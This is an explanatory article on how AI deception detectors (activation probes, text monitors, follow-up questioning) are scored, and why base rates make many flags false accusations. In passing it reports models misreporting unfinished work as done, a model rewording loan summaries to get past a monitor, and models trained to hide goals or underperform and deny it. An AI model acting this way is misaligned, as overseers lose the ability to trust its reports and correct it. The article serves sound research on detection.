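# Base rates and false accusations in the use of AI deception detectors

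## What does an AI deception detector report, and when is a flag a false accusation?

An AI deception detector scores how likely a language model's output is to be deceptive. Language models are the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. They produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and that text can mislead in ways that are hard for users to notice. For example, a chatbot may invent a source, or a coding agent may report that the tests passed when it never ran them. Researchers build detectors to identify cases where the model had the truth available, in some sense, and wrote something else. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the main uses as raising an alert during safety tests or after release, and training models to deceive less.

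### Three ways to get a score

The first family of detectors uses the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The most common form, written as σ(w·h + b) in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), multiplies the activations h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The probe learns its weights from examples already labelled honest or deceptive, and researchers usually get the deceptive ones by ordering the model to lie. In one experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe then received the question and the reply without the instruction. Some probes are much larger,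 such as the small neural network that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained in *Telling FIBS*, which reads six layers at once across all the tokens of the last exchange.

A text monitor is a second language model that reads the transcript and grades it, so it needs no access to activations. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, gave GPT-5.5 Pro the whole transcript, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and had it rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence that the model had lied. A monitor's performance depends heavily on what it reads. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes failures by a monitor that saw the written reasoning but not the final answer. The reasoning mentioned that the model's tools were down, and sometimes included a plan to disclose this, but the final answer presented unverified work as finished.

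The third approach is to keep asking questions. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, wrote 48 yes/no questions, many of them unrelated to the suspected lie. They put each one to the model separately, resetting the conversation in between, and fed the pattern of answers to a simple classifier. The method does not depend on a confession. One of the paper's authors, in the post *I don’t find the lie detection results that surprising*, reported a quick check on a single dataset. When asked whether its previous statement was accurate, a lying model answered "yes" 73% of the time and an honest one 95%. The honest model said "yes" only about 1.3 times as often, so the author's description of that answer as strong evidence of honesty seems generous. A "no" is more informative, but the honest model apparently gave that answer too, about one time in twenty.

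The families overlap. Cooney and colleagues ask the model directly whether it lied, and their "Did-You-Lie" probe then reads the activations at the answer, whatever the answer is. While building the probe's training set, they too had to discard cases in which an honest model falsely said it had lied.

### From score to flag

A score does nothing until somebody picks a threshold. Cooney and colleagues counted a reply as a lie when their text monitor gave it 8 or more, a cut-off they chose by judgement. For their probes they ran the detector over ordinary instruction-following replies and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. Every case then lands in one of four boxes. Suppose a test set contains 100 deceptive replies and 100 non-deceptive ones (the counts here are invented):

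| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive** | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) |
| **Not deceptive** | 5 (false positives) | 95 (correctly passed) |

Recall is the share of deceptive cases that the detector flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags, here 5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest cases that the detector passes, here 95%, which gives 87.5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 out of 85, or 94%.

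Precision tells someone how far to trust a flag, and it is the only one of the four measures that depends on the base rate, the share of deceptive cases among everything examined. Half the replies in the invented test are deceptive, but real traffic may contain far fewer, which would lower the precision. The same caution applies to published figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a monitor reading the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking, in conversations representative of real use. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%, but it used an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. The 81% applies to the 2.1% of responses flagged from gpt-5-thinking only if deception is about as common in those representative conversations as in the internal dataset.

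Research papers more often report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.5, honest cases tend to score higher than deceptive ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) measured one published deception probe at 0.196 on a set of role-played answers.

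AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but is a poor guide to how any of them will perform in use. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working under pressure, includes a probe for falsified reports with an AUROC of 0.979. That probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold was set for a 2% false-positive rate, and 18.9% at a 1% rate. AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, including lax ones that nobody would use. Under a strict limit on false alarms, the detection rate depends heavily on the few honest cases with the highest scores, because the threshold has to be set high enough to exclude most of them.

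### What "deception" stands for

All of these measures assume that someone has already labeled each case as deceptive or not, and researchers do this in different ways. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model falsely telling a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The model may have no good information and have produced a plausible sentence. It may have seen the negative evidence but been rewarded in training for agreeing with users. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. The sentence is the same in all three cases, which differ in the best explanation of how it came about.

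A **false statement** is the easiest target to define because it depends only on the facts, such as whether the supplement works. A **knowing falsehood** also requires the model to believe that the statement is false. "Believe" is a loaded word for a language model, so researchers replace it with something they can check. Pacchiardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under ordinary prompting. Hollinsworth and colleagues credit a model with a belief if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model states it once they remove some pressure to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without absorbing it.

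Under this definition, a knowing falsehood can be true. If a model believes a meeting is on Tuesday but writes "Wednesday", it has stated a knowing falsehood even if the meeting is on Wednesday. A more awkward problem in practice is that a lie and an honest statement can look the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models, one of them trained to have a certain hidden goal, and had both deny having that goal. Only the model with the hidden goal was lying, but with the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form and no reader could have told them apart.

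*Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), by Apollo Research, defines **strategic deception** as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Apollo, a group that tests AI systems for this behaviour, treats it as a matter of degree. Smith and colleagues borrow a comparison from animal behaviour. An opossum playing dead creates a false belief by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Language models can be hard to place on that scale. In one of their examples, a model was trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been planning to conceal something or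 have picked up a habit of phrasing. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training was so narrow, but they think only further experiments could settle it.

A detector built for one of these targets can therefore be right about that target and wrong about another. Someone can deceive strategically using only true sentences, which a detector of knowing falsehoods isn't designed to catch. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading truths from their aim. Role-play creates the opposite problem, because it produces falsehoods that may involve no intent to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues told models to play flat-earthers and medieval physicians, and labelled the resulting falsehoods as lies because they contradicted what the same model says in its default role. They chose this label because a user exposed to a false claim may be harmed whatever produced it. They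 also grant that these are not clear examples of deception, and Smith and colleagues doubt whether a model following an instruction to play a deceiver intends to deceive anybody. So a probe that flags the flat-earther is correct on von Klinski and colleagues' benchmark, but an auditor who read the same flag as evidence of scheming would be making a false accusation.

Text monitors use other definitions. OpenAI's GPT-5 card counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The "overselling" rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers any report that would leave a reasonable user with an overly favorable impression of the work, and it explicitly disregards whether the assistant lied on purpose. Both are worth measuring, but a rate measured under one definition may be quoted as if it were measured under another,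 because the word "deception" fits all of the definitions.

### The unit of the verdict

A verdict can also apply to a token, a response, a whole conversation, or the model itself. Many probes score each token and then average the scores over the response, and a threshold suited to single tokens may not suit the averages. A badly set threshold can change a study's main result. Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which a probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. When they corrected a discrepancy in the released code for calibrating the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

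For agents, which carry out long chains of actions, the natural unit to score is a single step. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored every step of each run. When an agent had secret instructions to pursue a side task, they counted its steps as deceptive only from the first move towards that task, and treated earlier steps as honest. An honest run is more likely to be flagged than any one of its steps, because each step is another chance for error. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest steps and the errors are independent, an honest run of 50 steps has about a 39% chance of at least one flag. Errors within a run probably cluster, which would lower that number, but Hollinsworth and colleagues still had to use a more specific follow-up question on their longer tasks to keep false positives down. *AgentDecept* reports its 2% false-positive rate per neutral turn but its 56.8% recall per run,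 so the chance of wrongly flagging an honest run could be well above 2%.

The most ambitious claims are about the model itself. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, and they conclude that current detectors cannot support such claims. Comparing two models is more modest. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) called the model "more aligned" than its predecessor, partly because it drew about 53% fewer flags at the higher severity levels in simulated coding work inside the company. Those flags cover many kinds of overreach as well as deception. A comparison like this can still be valid with a fair number of false positives, provided the monitor makes them equally often on both models. That is a big assumption, because models differ in how they write out their reasoning and the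 monitor reads that reasoning. OpenAI presents the result as one additional signal about risk within the company.

### When a flag becomes an accusation

A flag is a score above a threshold. It becomes an accusation only when someone acts on it as though it established deception, or reports the output or the model as deceptive. The accusation is false if the output was not deceptive, even if the detector does well on benchmarks.

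OpenAI's system cards include one case where flags could become false accusations and another where the company avoided this. The GPT-5 card reports that gpt-5-thinking was more deceptive than o3 in only one category, leaving out citations that its instructions required. It adds that in many of those cases there were no relevant citations to give. The published deception rate still counts those omissions, and a reader who skips the caveat will take them for dishonesty. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's simulations predicted more flags for fabricated facts, but the company gave the increase little weight because such cases were very rare and it knew the monitor for that category had lower precision.

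Most flags may turn out to be false accusations, like the one over the missing citations. Deliberate deception could be rare in ordinary use, while honest mistakes, role-play and inconsistency are common. If so, even a detector with excellent test results will mostly flag output that isn't deceptive. Ignoring the flags would mean missing the few real cases, which are the reason for having a detector. Developers and auditors therefore have to decide which flags to check, how to check them, and how much to claim in public afterwards.

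## Why can an accurate detector be wrong about most of what it flags?

In a made-up example, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% checks a million chatbot responses, of which 1 in 1,000 is deceptive. It flags 800 of the 1,000 deceptive responses, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 that aren't deceptive. Only 800 of its 10,790 flags are right, a precision of 7.4%. Someone who treated every flag as a finding would make more than twelve false accusations for each correct one.

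Most of the detector's flags are wrong, even though it is working properly, because honest responses outnumber deceptive ones by 999 to 1 ("honest" here means not deceptive, so it includes mistakes). The detector flags 1% of honest responses and 80% of deceptive ones. In 100,000 responses, that is about 999 honest ones and 80 deceptive ones.

### Bayes' theorem, and a quicker way to use it

To get a general formula, write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. The chance that a random response is both deceptive and flagged is b × r. That same chance also equals the share of all responses that the detector flags, multiplied by the precision. The flagged share has two parts, br from deceptive responses and (1 − b)f from honest ones, so dividing gives:

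precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a detector. With the numbers above it comes to 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), or 7.4% again.

The odds version is easier to do in your head:

odds after a flag = odds before × (r ÷ f)

Statisticians call r ÷ f the likelihood ratio, and here it is 80. The odds of deception start at 1 to 999, and a flag multiplies them by 80, to 80 to 999, or about 1 to 12.5. Using odds separates the detector's contribution (the 80) from the traffic's (the 1 to 999). A ratio of 80 is strong evidence, but deception is so rare in this traffic that most flags are still false.

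People judge these probabilities badly without the formula. Tversky and Kahneman's *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1981) describes a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who gets colours right 80% of the time says the cab was blue. The odds that it was blue are 15/85 × 80/20, or 12 to 17, which is a probability of 41%. People typically answered 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the mix of cabs.

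Doctors also misread false-positive rates. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in which 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School estimated the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test has a 5% false-positive rate. Almost half said 95%, and only 11 gave the right answer, which is about 2%. Those who said 95% had apparently turned "5% of healthy people test positive" into "5% of people who test positive are healthy". An auditor could make the same mistake with the million responses by reading a 1% false-positive rate as a 1% chance that a given flag is wrong, when the real chance is 92.6%.

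### Meehl and Rosen's standard

The argument is much older than language models. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, the psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied it to the tests that clinicians used to diagnose patients. They noticed that their colleagues tended to equate a sign's sensitivity (recall) with its predictive accuracy (precision), according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later study of the same error. Meehl and Rosen also complained that published studies of such tests almost never reported base rates, which made most of the tests hard to evaluate.

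By Meehl and Rosen's standard, a test should produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. Vrieze's teaching slides, *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem* (2016), give an example from a questionnaire scale that psychologists use to spot exaggerated symptoms. When 45% of the people tested were true cases, one cut-off classified 82% of all those tested correctly, compared with 55% for calling everybody a non-case. When only 16% were true cases, the same cut-off classified 74% correctly, compared with 84% for calling everybody a non-case.

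The invented detector fails this standard. It makes 10,190 errors in a million responses (9,990 false flags and 200 misses), while a rule that labels nothing deceptive makes only 1,000. But this comparison treats a missed deceptive response and a false flag as equally bad, and the rule never finds any deception. Someone who reads only the 10,790 flagged responses, about 1% of the total, will see 800 of the 1,000 deceptive ones. A flag raises the chance of deception 74-fold, from 0.1% to 7.4%, so the detector is quite useful for deciding which responses to read, but a flag alone can't establish that a response is deceptive.

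### False flags per true flag

A precision of 7.4% can sound like a technicality, so it may help to count the false flags that come with each true one. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which used this count to show how many innocent employees spy screening would implicate, calls it the false positive index:

false positive index = (1 − b)f / (br)

It is the odds after a flag turned upside down. For the same detector and the same million responses:

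| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 400,000 | 5,000 | 98.8% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 89.9% | 0.11 |
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% | 12.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 125 |

From 1 in 10 downwards, the number of false flags hardly moves. The true flags disappear from among them.

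The detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, roughly a twelfth of the original 1%, for half its flags to be right when 1 in 1,000 responses is a lie. It would then wrongly flag about 800 of the 999,000 honest responses, the same as the number of lies it catches. Improving recall to catch every lie would raise precision only from 7.4% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 44.5%.

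In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) reached the same conclusion about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small site with one security officer, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions, each affecting one event. If the software detects 70% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless event in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms are real. Detecting every intrusion would raise that only to 66%. With a false alarm on 1 event in 1,000, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring. Several systems with published results had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than the site would need.

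The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the index far more than accuracy or threshold does, while Axelsson emphasizes false alarms. The formula is consistent with both. Base rates account for most of the differences in precision because they vary over several powers of ten from one setting to another. A detector's designers usually can't change the base rate, but they can work on the false-positive rate.

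### Why the usual scores hide the problem

The detector in the table has a balanced accuracy of 89.5% at every base rate. Balanced accuracy also weights recall and false-positive rate equally, so a detector with 99% recall and a 20% false-positive rate scores 89.5% too. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that second detector's precision is 0.5%.

Similarly, AUROC does not reflect the base rate, because it always compares one deceptive case with one honest one, whatever their proportions in real traffic. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors of agents that have obeyed instructions planted by an attacker. This is a different problem from lying, but the same arithmetic applies. They ran one published monitor on two underlying language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the AUROCs on one benchmark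 were almost identical, at 0.930 and 0.934. With the monitor's own alert rule, however, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless runs and the Claude version 3.8%, with recall close to 90% for both. If 2% of runs were hijacked, precision would be 9.6% for the Llama version and 32% for the Claude version.

Benchmarks still help with choosing between detectors. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that check whether citations are real, compares them using the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. At fixed thresholds, the tool with the higher ratio has the higher precision at any base rate, so the ranking carries over to real use even though precision changes with the base rate. If 2% of citations were fabricated, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. A flag would roughly double the odds that a citation was fabricated, which is weak evidence for an accusation. Two models that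 flagged citations more aggressively caught at least 89% of the fabrications, but their precision at the same base rate would be below 3%.

### Long tasks give more chances for error

When a detector scores every step of an agent's task and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n honest steps is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the false-positive rate per step. If f is 1%, that chance is 9.6% for 10 steps, 39.5% for the 50-step run mentioned earlier and 63% for 100 steps. To wrongly flag only 1% of honest 50-step tasks, the detector would need an f of about 0.02%.

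Recall also rises with length, but not nearly enough to offset the rise in false positives. Suppose a deceptive task contains one deceptive step among 50, and a flag on any step flags the whole task. The detector then flags 88% of deceptive tasks, some of them for the wrong step, and 39.5% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 80 to about 2.2. If 1 in 1,000 tasks is deceptive, only about 1 in 450 flagged tasks is deceptive.

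In practice, a detector's errors tend to cluster, because steps in the same task share a topic, a style and a set of instructions. If an agent is helping to write a crime novel and the detector wrongly flags one invented alibi, it will probably flag others. If the detector flagged either every step of an honest task or none, a 1% error rate per step would mean that it flagged only 1% of honest tasks. Suppose instead that, with the same error rate, half of the errors come from 2% of honest tasks, where the detector flags a quarter of the steps, and the rest are spread evenly over the other honest tasks. Then it flags about 24% of honest 50-step tasks.

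That is better than 39.5%, but the novel-writing agent is now almost certain to be flagged at least once, and probably a dozen times. Someone who treated each flag as independent evidence would multiply the odds of deception by 80 every time and soon be sure of a deception that never happened. Repeated flags from one detector on one task are very highly correlated, and Vrieze warns that correlated tests are tricky to combine and that independent ones are rare.

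The monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested raises alerts using the any-step rule. On a second benchmark, its Llama version flagged 22% of the runs that nobody had hijacked.

### What if nobody knows the base rate?

The base rate of deception in AI output is unknown, so the precision in any single row of the table is a guess. That is a reason to give several rows. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against scams, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, and separately for settings where the base rates differ.

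With a likelihood ratio of 80, a flag is equally likely to be true or false when the prior odds of deception are 1 to 80, which is a base rate of about 1.2%. Anyone confident that the base rate is well under 1% can therefore conclude that most of this detector's flags would be false, without knowing whether deception occurs in 1 response in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000. The base rate could easily be that low for strategic deception but not for a broad category like overselling finished work, so the conclusion depends on which definition of deception the detector is meant to use.

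The number of flags sets an upper limit on how many responses are deceptive, but no useful lower limit. With 10,790 flags and a recall of 80%, the million responses can include at most about 13,500 deceptive ones, even if every flag is right. They may also include none, because a detector with a false-positive rate of 1.08% instead of 1% would produce about the same number of flags from traffic with no deception, and few test sets are large enough to tell those two rates apart.

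The base rate also depends on whether papers or individual references are counted. *HALLMARK* cites a count of 53 papers with suspect references among 4,841 at a large AI conference, or 1.1%. The share of individual references that are suspect would be far lower, since each paper has many, and that lower share is the right base rate for a tool that checks references one at a time.

### Stress tests and ordinary use

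Test sets are near the top of the table. Researchers who study deception put models in situations that provoke it, because otherwise they would have hardly any examples. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or malfunctioning agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. On the set with the lowest share, the invented detector would have a precision of 94%.

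*MMSE in primary care practice* describes a short memory and reasoning test for dementia that performs relatively well in specialist clinics, where many patients are impaired. A family doctor sees fewer impaired patients, so a positive result there is more likely to be wrong. Likewise, the same deception detector score can be good evidence in a stress test but weak evidence in an ordinary customer's chat. Developers can raise the base rate in ordinary use by checking only where deception is more likely or matters more, much as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests concentrating checks on high-value decisions.

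Estimating a detector's precision in a new setting means adjusting the false-positive rate as well as the base rate, because the honest cases differ too. One of the simple classifiers that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of hard negatives, the harmless runs that resemble attacks. With 2% of runs hijacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were hard negatives. A false-positive rate from a benchmark full of role-play and fiction could therefore be too high an estimate for a customer-service bot but about right for a story-writing app.

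## What besides deception can make a model's statements disagree with its beliefs?

Hard negatives, the honest cases that resemble deception, have several causes. A model may have its facts wrong or give a false account of why it answered as it did. Its answers also vary by chance from one sample to the next. A prompt can change what the model believes or assign it a role, and training can leave it with a habit of saying something false whenever a certain cue appears. In each case, the statement may disagree with other evidence about the model's beliefs, and a detector may flag it.

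### Mistakes and chance

An ordinary mistake involves no real disagreement between statement and belief. If a model gets an event wrong because the event happened after its training data ends, it had no correct information to withhold. The mistake looks like a lie only to someone who assumes the model had that information.

Sometimes the tester has the facts wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked a dataset built from multiple-choice questions on hazardous science, in which an answer counted as a lie if the model chose correctly under ordinary phrasings but wrongly after the user announced a harmful purpose. A second model, used as a checker, disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker makes mistakes too, but spot checks by hand suggested that about a third of the underlying questions may be faulty. If the official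 answer is wrong, the dataset can label a correct answer as a lie.

A model's statement can disagree with its beliefs by chance, because language models usually pick each token at random from likely candidates. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, looked for sycophancy by asking a question neutrally and then again with a user's mistaken opinion attached. At first they counted any switch to the user's view as sycophantic, but adding an opinion sometimes moved answers at random, either towards it or away from it. Suppose that 12% of answers move towards the user's view and 9% move away (invented figures). The original method would count all 12% as sycophantic, although only the difference of 3 points suggests that the model is deferring to the user.

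Hopkins and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the correct answers and had it relabel the examples, and about 25% of the labels changed. For "self-sycophancy", where a model judges a text differently because the text is presented as its own, 46% of labels were unstable. These figures measure how often two labelling methods disagree, so they aren't error rates. GPT-5's reliability is uncertain because the comparison with a human annotator covered at most ten examples per category. The two agreed on all ten for sycophancy but on only seven of ten for unfaithful explanations, and seven of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Still, if nearly half the labels in a category are unstable, a detector's score on that category is weak evidence of whether the detector works.

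### Explanations the model makes up

Hopkins and colleagues got unfaithful explanations from a model by showing it example questions with a star next to each correct option, and then putting the star next to a wrong one. One question asked for the best way to record the size, number and weight of fish in several places. The right answer was "a chart", but when the star was next to "a graph", the model chose the graph and explained, without mentioning the star, that graphs are good for comparing quantities.

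The dataset labels that explanation a lie, but Hopkins and colleagues suggest it may not be one. The star may determine the answer while the model composes its explanation from the content of the question. If the first process passes no information to the second, the model has no access to the real cause of its choice and confabulates a reason without concealing anything. They did not examine the model's internals to test this. As evidence, they report that models were better at spotting lies when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves. That fits poor introspection, but it also fits their other suggestion, that a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

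People confabulate in much the same way. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments, described by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. The survey also reports that models use hints planted in a prompt but acknowledge them in only a minority of their written reasoning. That finding alone doesn't show whether the models hide the hint or fail to notice its effect. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) makes the second possibility more plausible. In its experiments, models learned a behaviour much earlier in training than they learned to describe it faithfully.

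However, models have some access to their own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that planted a concept in a model's activations and tested whether the model's self-report depended on that concept. The models could report accurately, but not consistently. Confabulation is therefore a plausible explanation whenever a model misdescribes its own reasoning, but it would be wrong to assume it every time.

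### False confessions

Poor introspection can also make an honest model appear deceptive. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model used in many published experiments, yes/no questions about hidden goals and behaviours. The standard version, with no hidden goal trained in, falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives (18%) and 3 of 11 about deliberate underperformance (27%). For example, it answered yes when asked whether it had a goal it was not meant to disclose. On four other traits, such as inventing citations, it falsely confessed on between 17.5% and 20% of the questions.

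They also questioned a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. It said "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret objective. It also confessed to having a secret objective to take over the world, though nobody had given it that objective.

The rate of false confessions varies a lot between models. Two newer Qwen models falsely confessed on at most 1 of 40 questions per trait, and three other models made no false confessions on the 11 questions about underperformance. The question sets are small, but they are enough to show that a "yes" from Llama 3.3 70B is poor evidence of a hidden goal. An auditor who wants to rely on confessions has to measure the false-confession rate of the model being audited.

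### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the clear examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They say a misleading answer may be an unplanned reflex, the model may be playing a role, or the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

The opossum and the poker player mentioned earlier belong to a scale of deception adapted from research on animals. A stick insect is at the bottom because it misleads predators with its body and cannot stop. The poker player is at the top. The opossum is in the middle, along with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining even when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably following a habit.

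Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Smith and colleagues think such a model is probably like the dog, since nothing suggests that it wants Alice to believe anything in particular. Hopkins and colleagues suspect the same of some of their sycophancy cases, where the model had little confidence in its answer and the framing may have been enough to change it. This is one of their explanations for their detectors doing poorly on new kinds of lie.

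Even evidence of a plan would not show where its objective came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that training, the prompt or the software around an agent may have supplied it. In that case, the deception may be real, but it is not evidence that the model has a further goal of its own.

Role-play is a problem because researchers rely on it to get deceptive examples. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, which MASK would count as dishonest. But its reply also described the agent's rigid posture and rush of adrenaline, as in a novel. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in that situation. They also asked several models whether MASK's prompts were likely to come up in real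 use, and nearly all found most groups of the prompts much less plausible than prompts from working applications. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious, but it can't explain the narration, which Gemini added without being asked.

In plainer cases, a false sentence fools nobody. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, includes test cases involving sarcasm, a game called "Wrong Answers Only", and the translation of a deceptive passage from creative writing. A probe that flags these probably detects false content regardless of the speaker's intent.

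Sometimes a prompt seems to change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing, and only strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak changed its answer. When they instead told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it stopped when asked. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" is false but sincere. Gemini may just have been obeying the system prompt, but its different response to the "pretend" prompt makes this less likely without quite ruling it out.

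This explanation can be applied too widely. Hopkins and colleagues apply it to a model playing a drug company's press officer, who blames a recall on faulty packaging. They suggest the model may hold different beliefs while in the role. But its instructions give possible contamination as the reason for the recall, so role-play seems a better innocent explanation than a changed belief. Under either explanation, a real customer who received that answer would be misled.

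### Can a detector leave intent aside?

One response is to ignore intent and look for statements the model knows are false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. This works well when the transcript contains the truth. If a tool reports three failed tests and the agent tells the user that everything passed, an annotator can label the example without knowing what the agent wanted. Such examples are also easier to collect. Smith and colleagues consider the approach promising and note that it could catch strategic deception whenever the deceiver says something it knows is false.

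Ground truth is harder to establish when it depends on the model's own beliefs. For one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer in ten out of ten neutral attempts. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. This filter is fairly strict, but a question on which the model gives its usual answer only 90% of the time would still pass about 35% of the time.

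All three problems also recur in a new form. A model that answers wrongly when it sees a trigger may believe the answer is false, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is debatable whether a line of fiction is a false statement. And a model that states a belief under a neutral prompt may not hold that belief under the prompt that produced the supposed lie.

Cooney and colleagues trained two versions of a model to underperform on maths questions in English and to deny doing so. Both seemed to have absorbed the goal, because they reasoned about underperforming on an average of 94% of maths questions unlike those in training. Yet when Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on one version, it barely separated false denials from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. They argue that the model does not necessarily believe it has the goal when asked about it. In support,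 they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour.

They may be right, and they did cross-check with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. But their explanation is also the one most favorable to the probe. If researchers can revise a label whenever it conflicts with the probe's output, the probe can never be shown to be wrong. The question would be easier to settle if they had chosen the test for belief before seeing the probe's scores.

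Even when a detector correctly flags a falsehood, the model may not have intended to deceive anyone, as in the flat-earther role-play. The falsehood might be a line in a story or a trained habit.

### A mixture of causes

How far hard negatives lower a detector's precision depends on how common each kind is. In this invented example, the detector checks 10,000 responses:

| Kind of response | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
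|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Role-play | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Deception | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Everything else | 9,690 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **about 138** |

Only 8 of the 138 flags mark deceptions, a precision of 5.8%. Confabulation and role-play make up 3% of the traffic but produce 120 of the about 130 false flags. A developer who measured the false-positive rate only on "everything else" would get 0.1% and expect about 44% of the flags to be correct.

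In this mixture, precision would improve most from setting aside role-plays and confabulations. If the detector stopped flagging "everything else", precision would rise only to about 6.3%. If someone could recognise all the role-plays from their context and set them aside, it would rise to 10%, and setting aside the confabulations as well would bring it to 45%. These results depend heavily on the invented numbers. With 100 deceptions instead of 10, and correspondingly fewer ordinary responses, precision would be about 38% before any sorting.

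### Tests that tell the causes apart

Each cause predicts something different about what happens when the question, the setting or the audience changes:

| Cause | Result that points to it |
|---|---|
| Factual error | The model gives the same false answer when asked neutrally |
| Random variation | The answer changes when the same prompt is run again |
| Confabulated explanation | Removing a cue changes the answer, but the model's explanation leaves the cue out even when it has no reason to hide it |
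| Changed belief | The model acts on the claim and keeps to it when told to stop role-playing |
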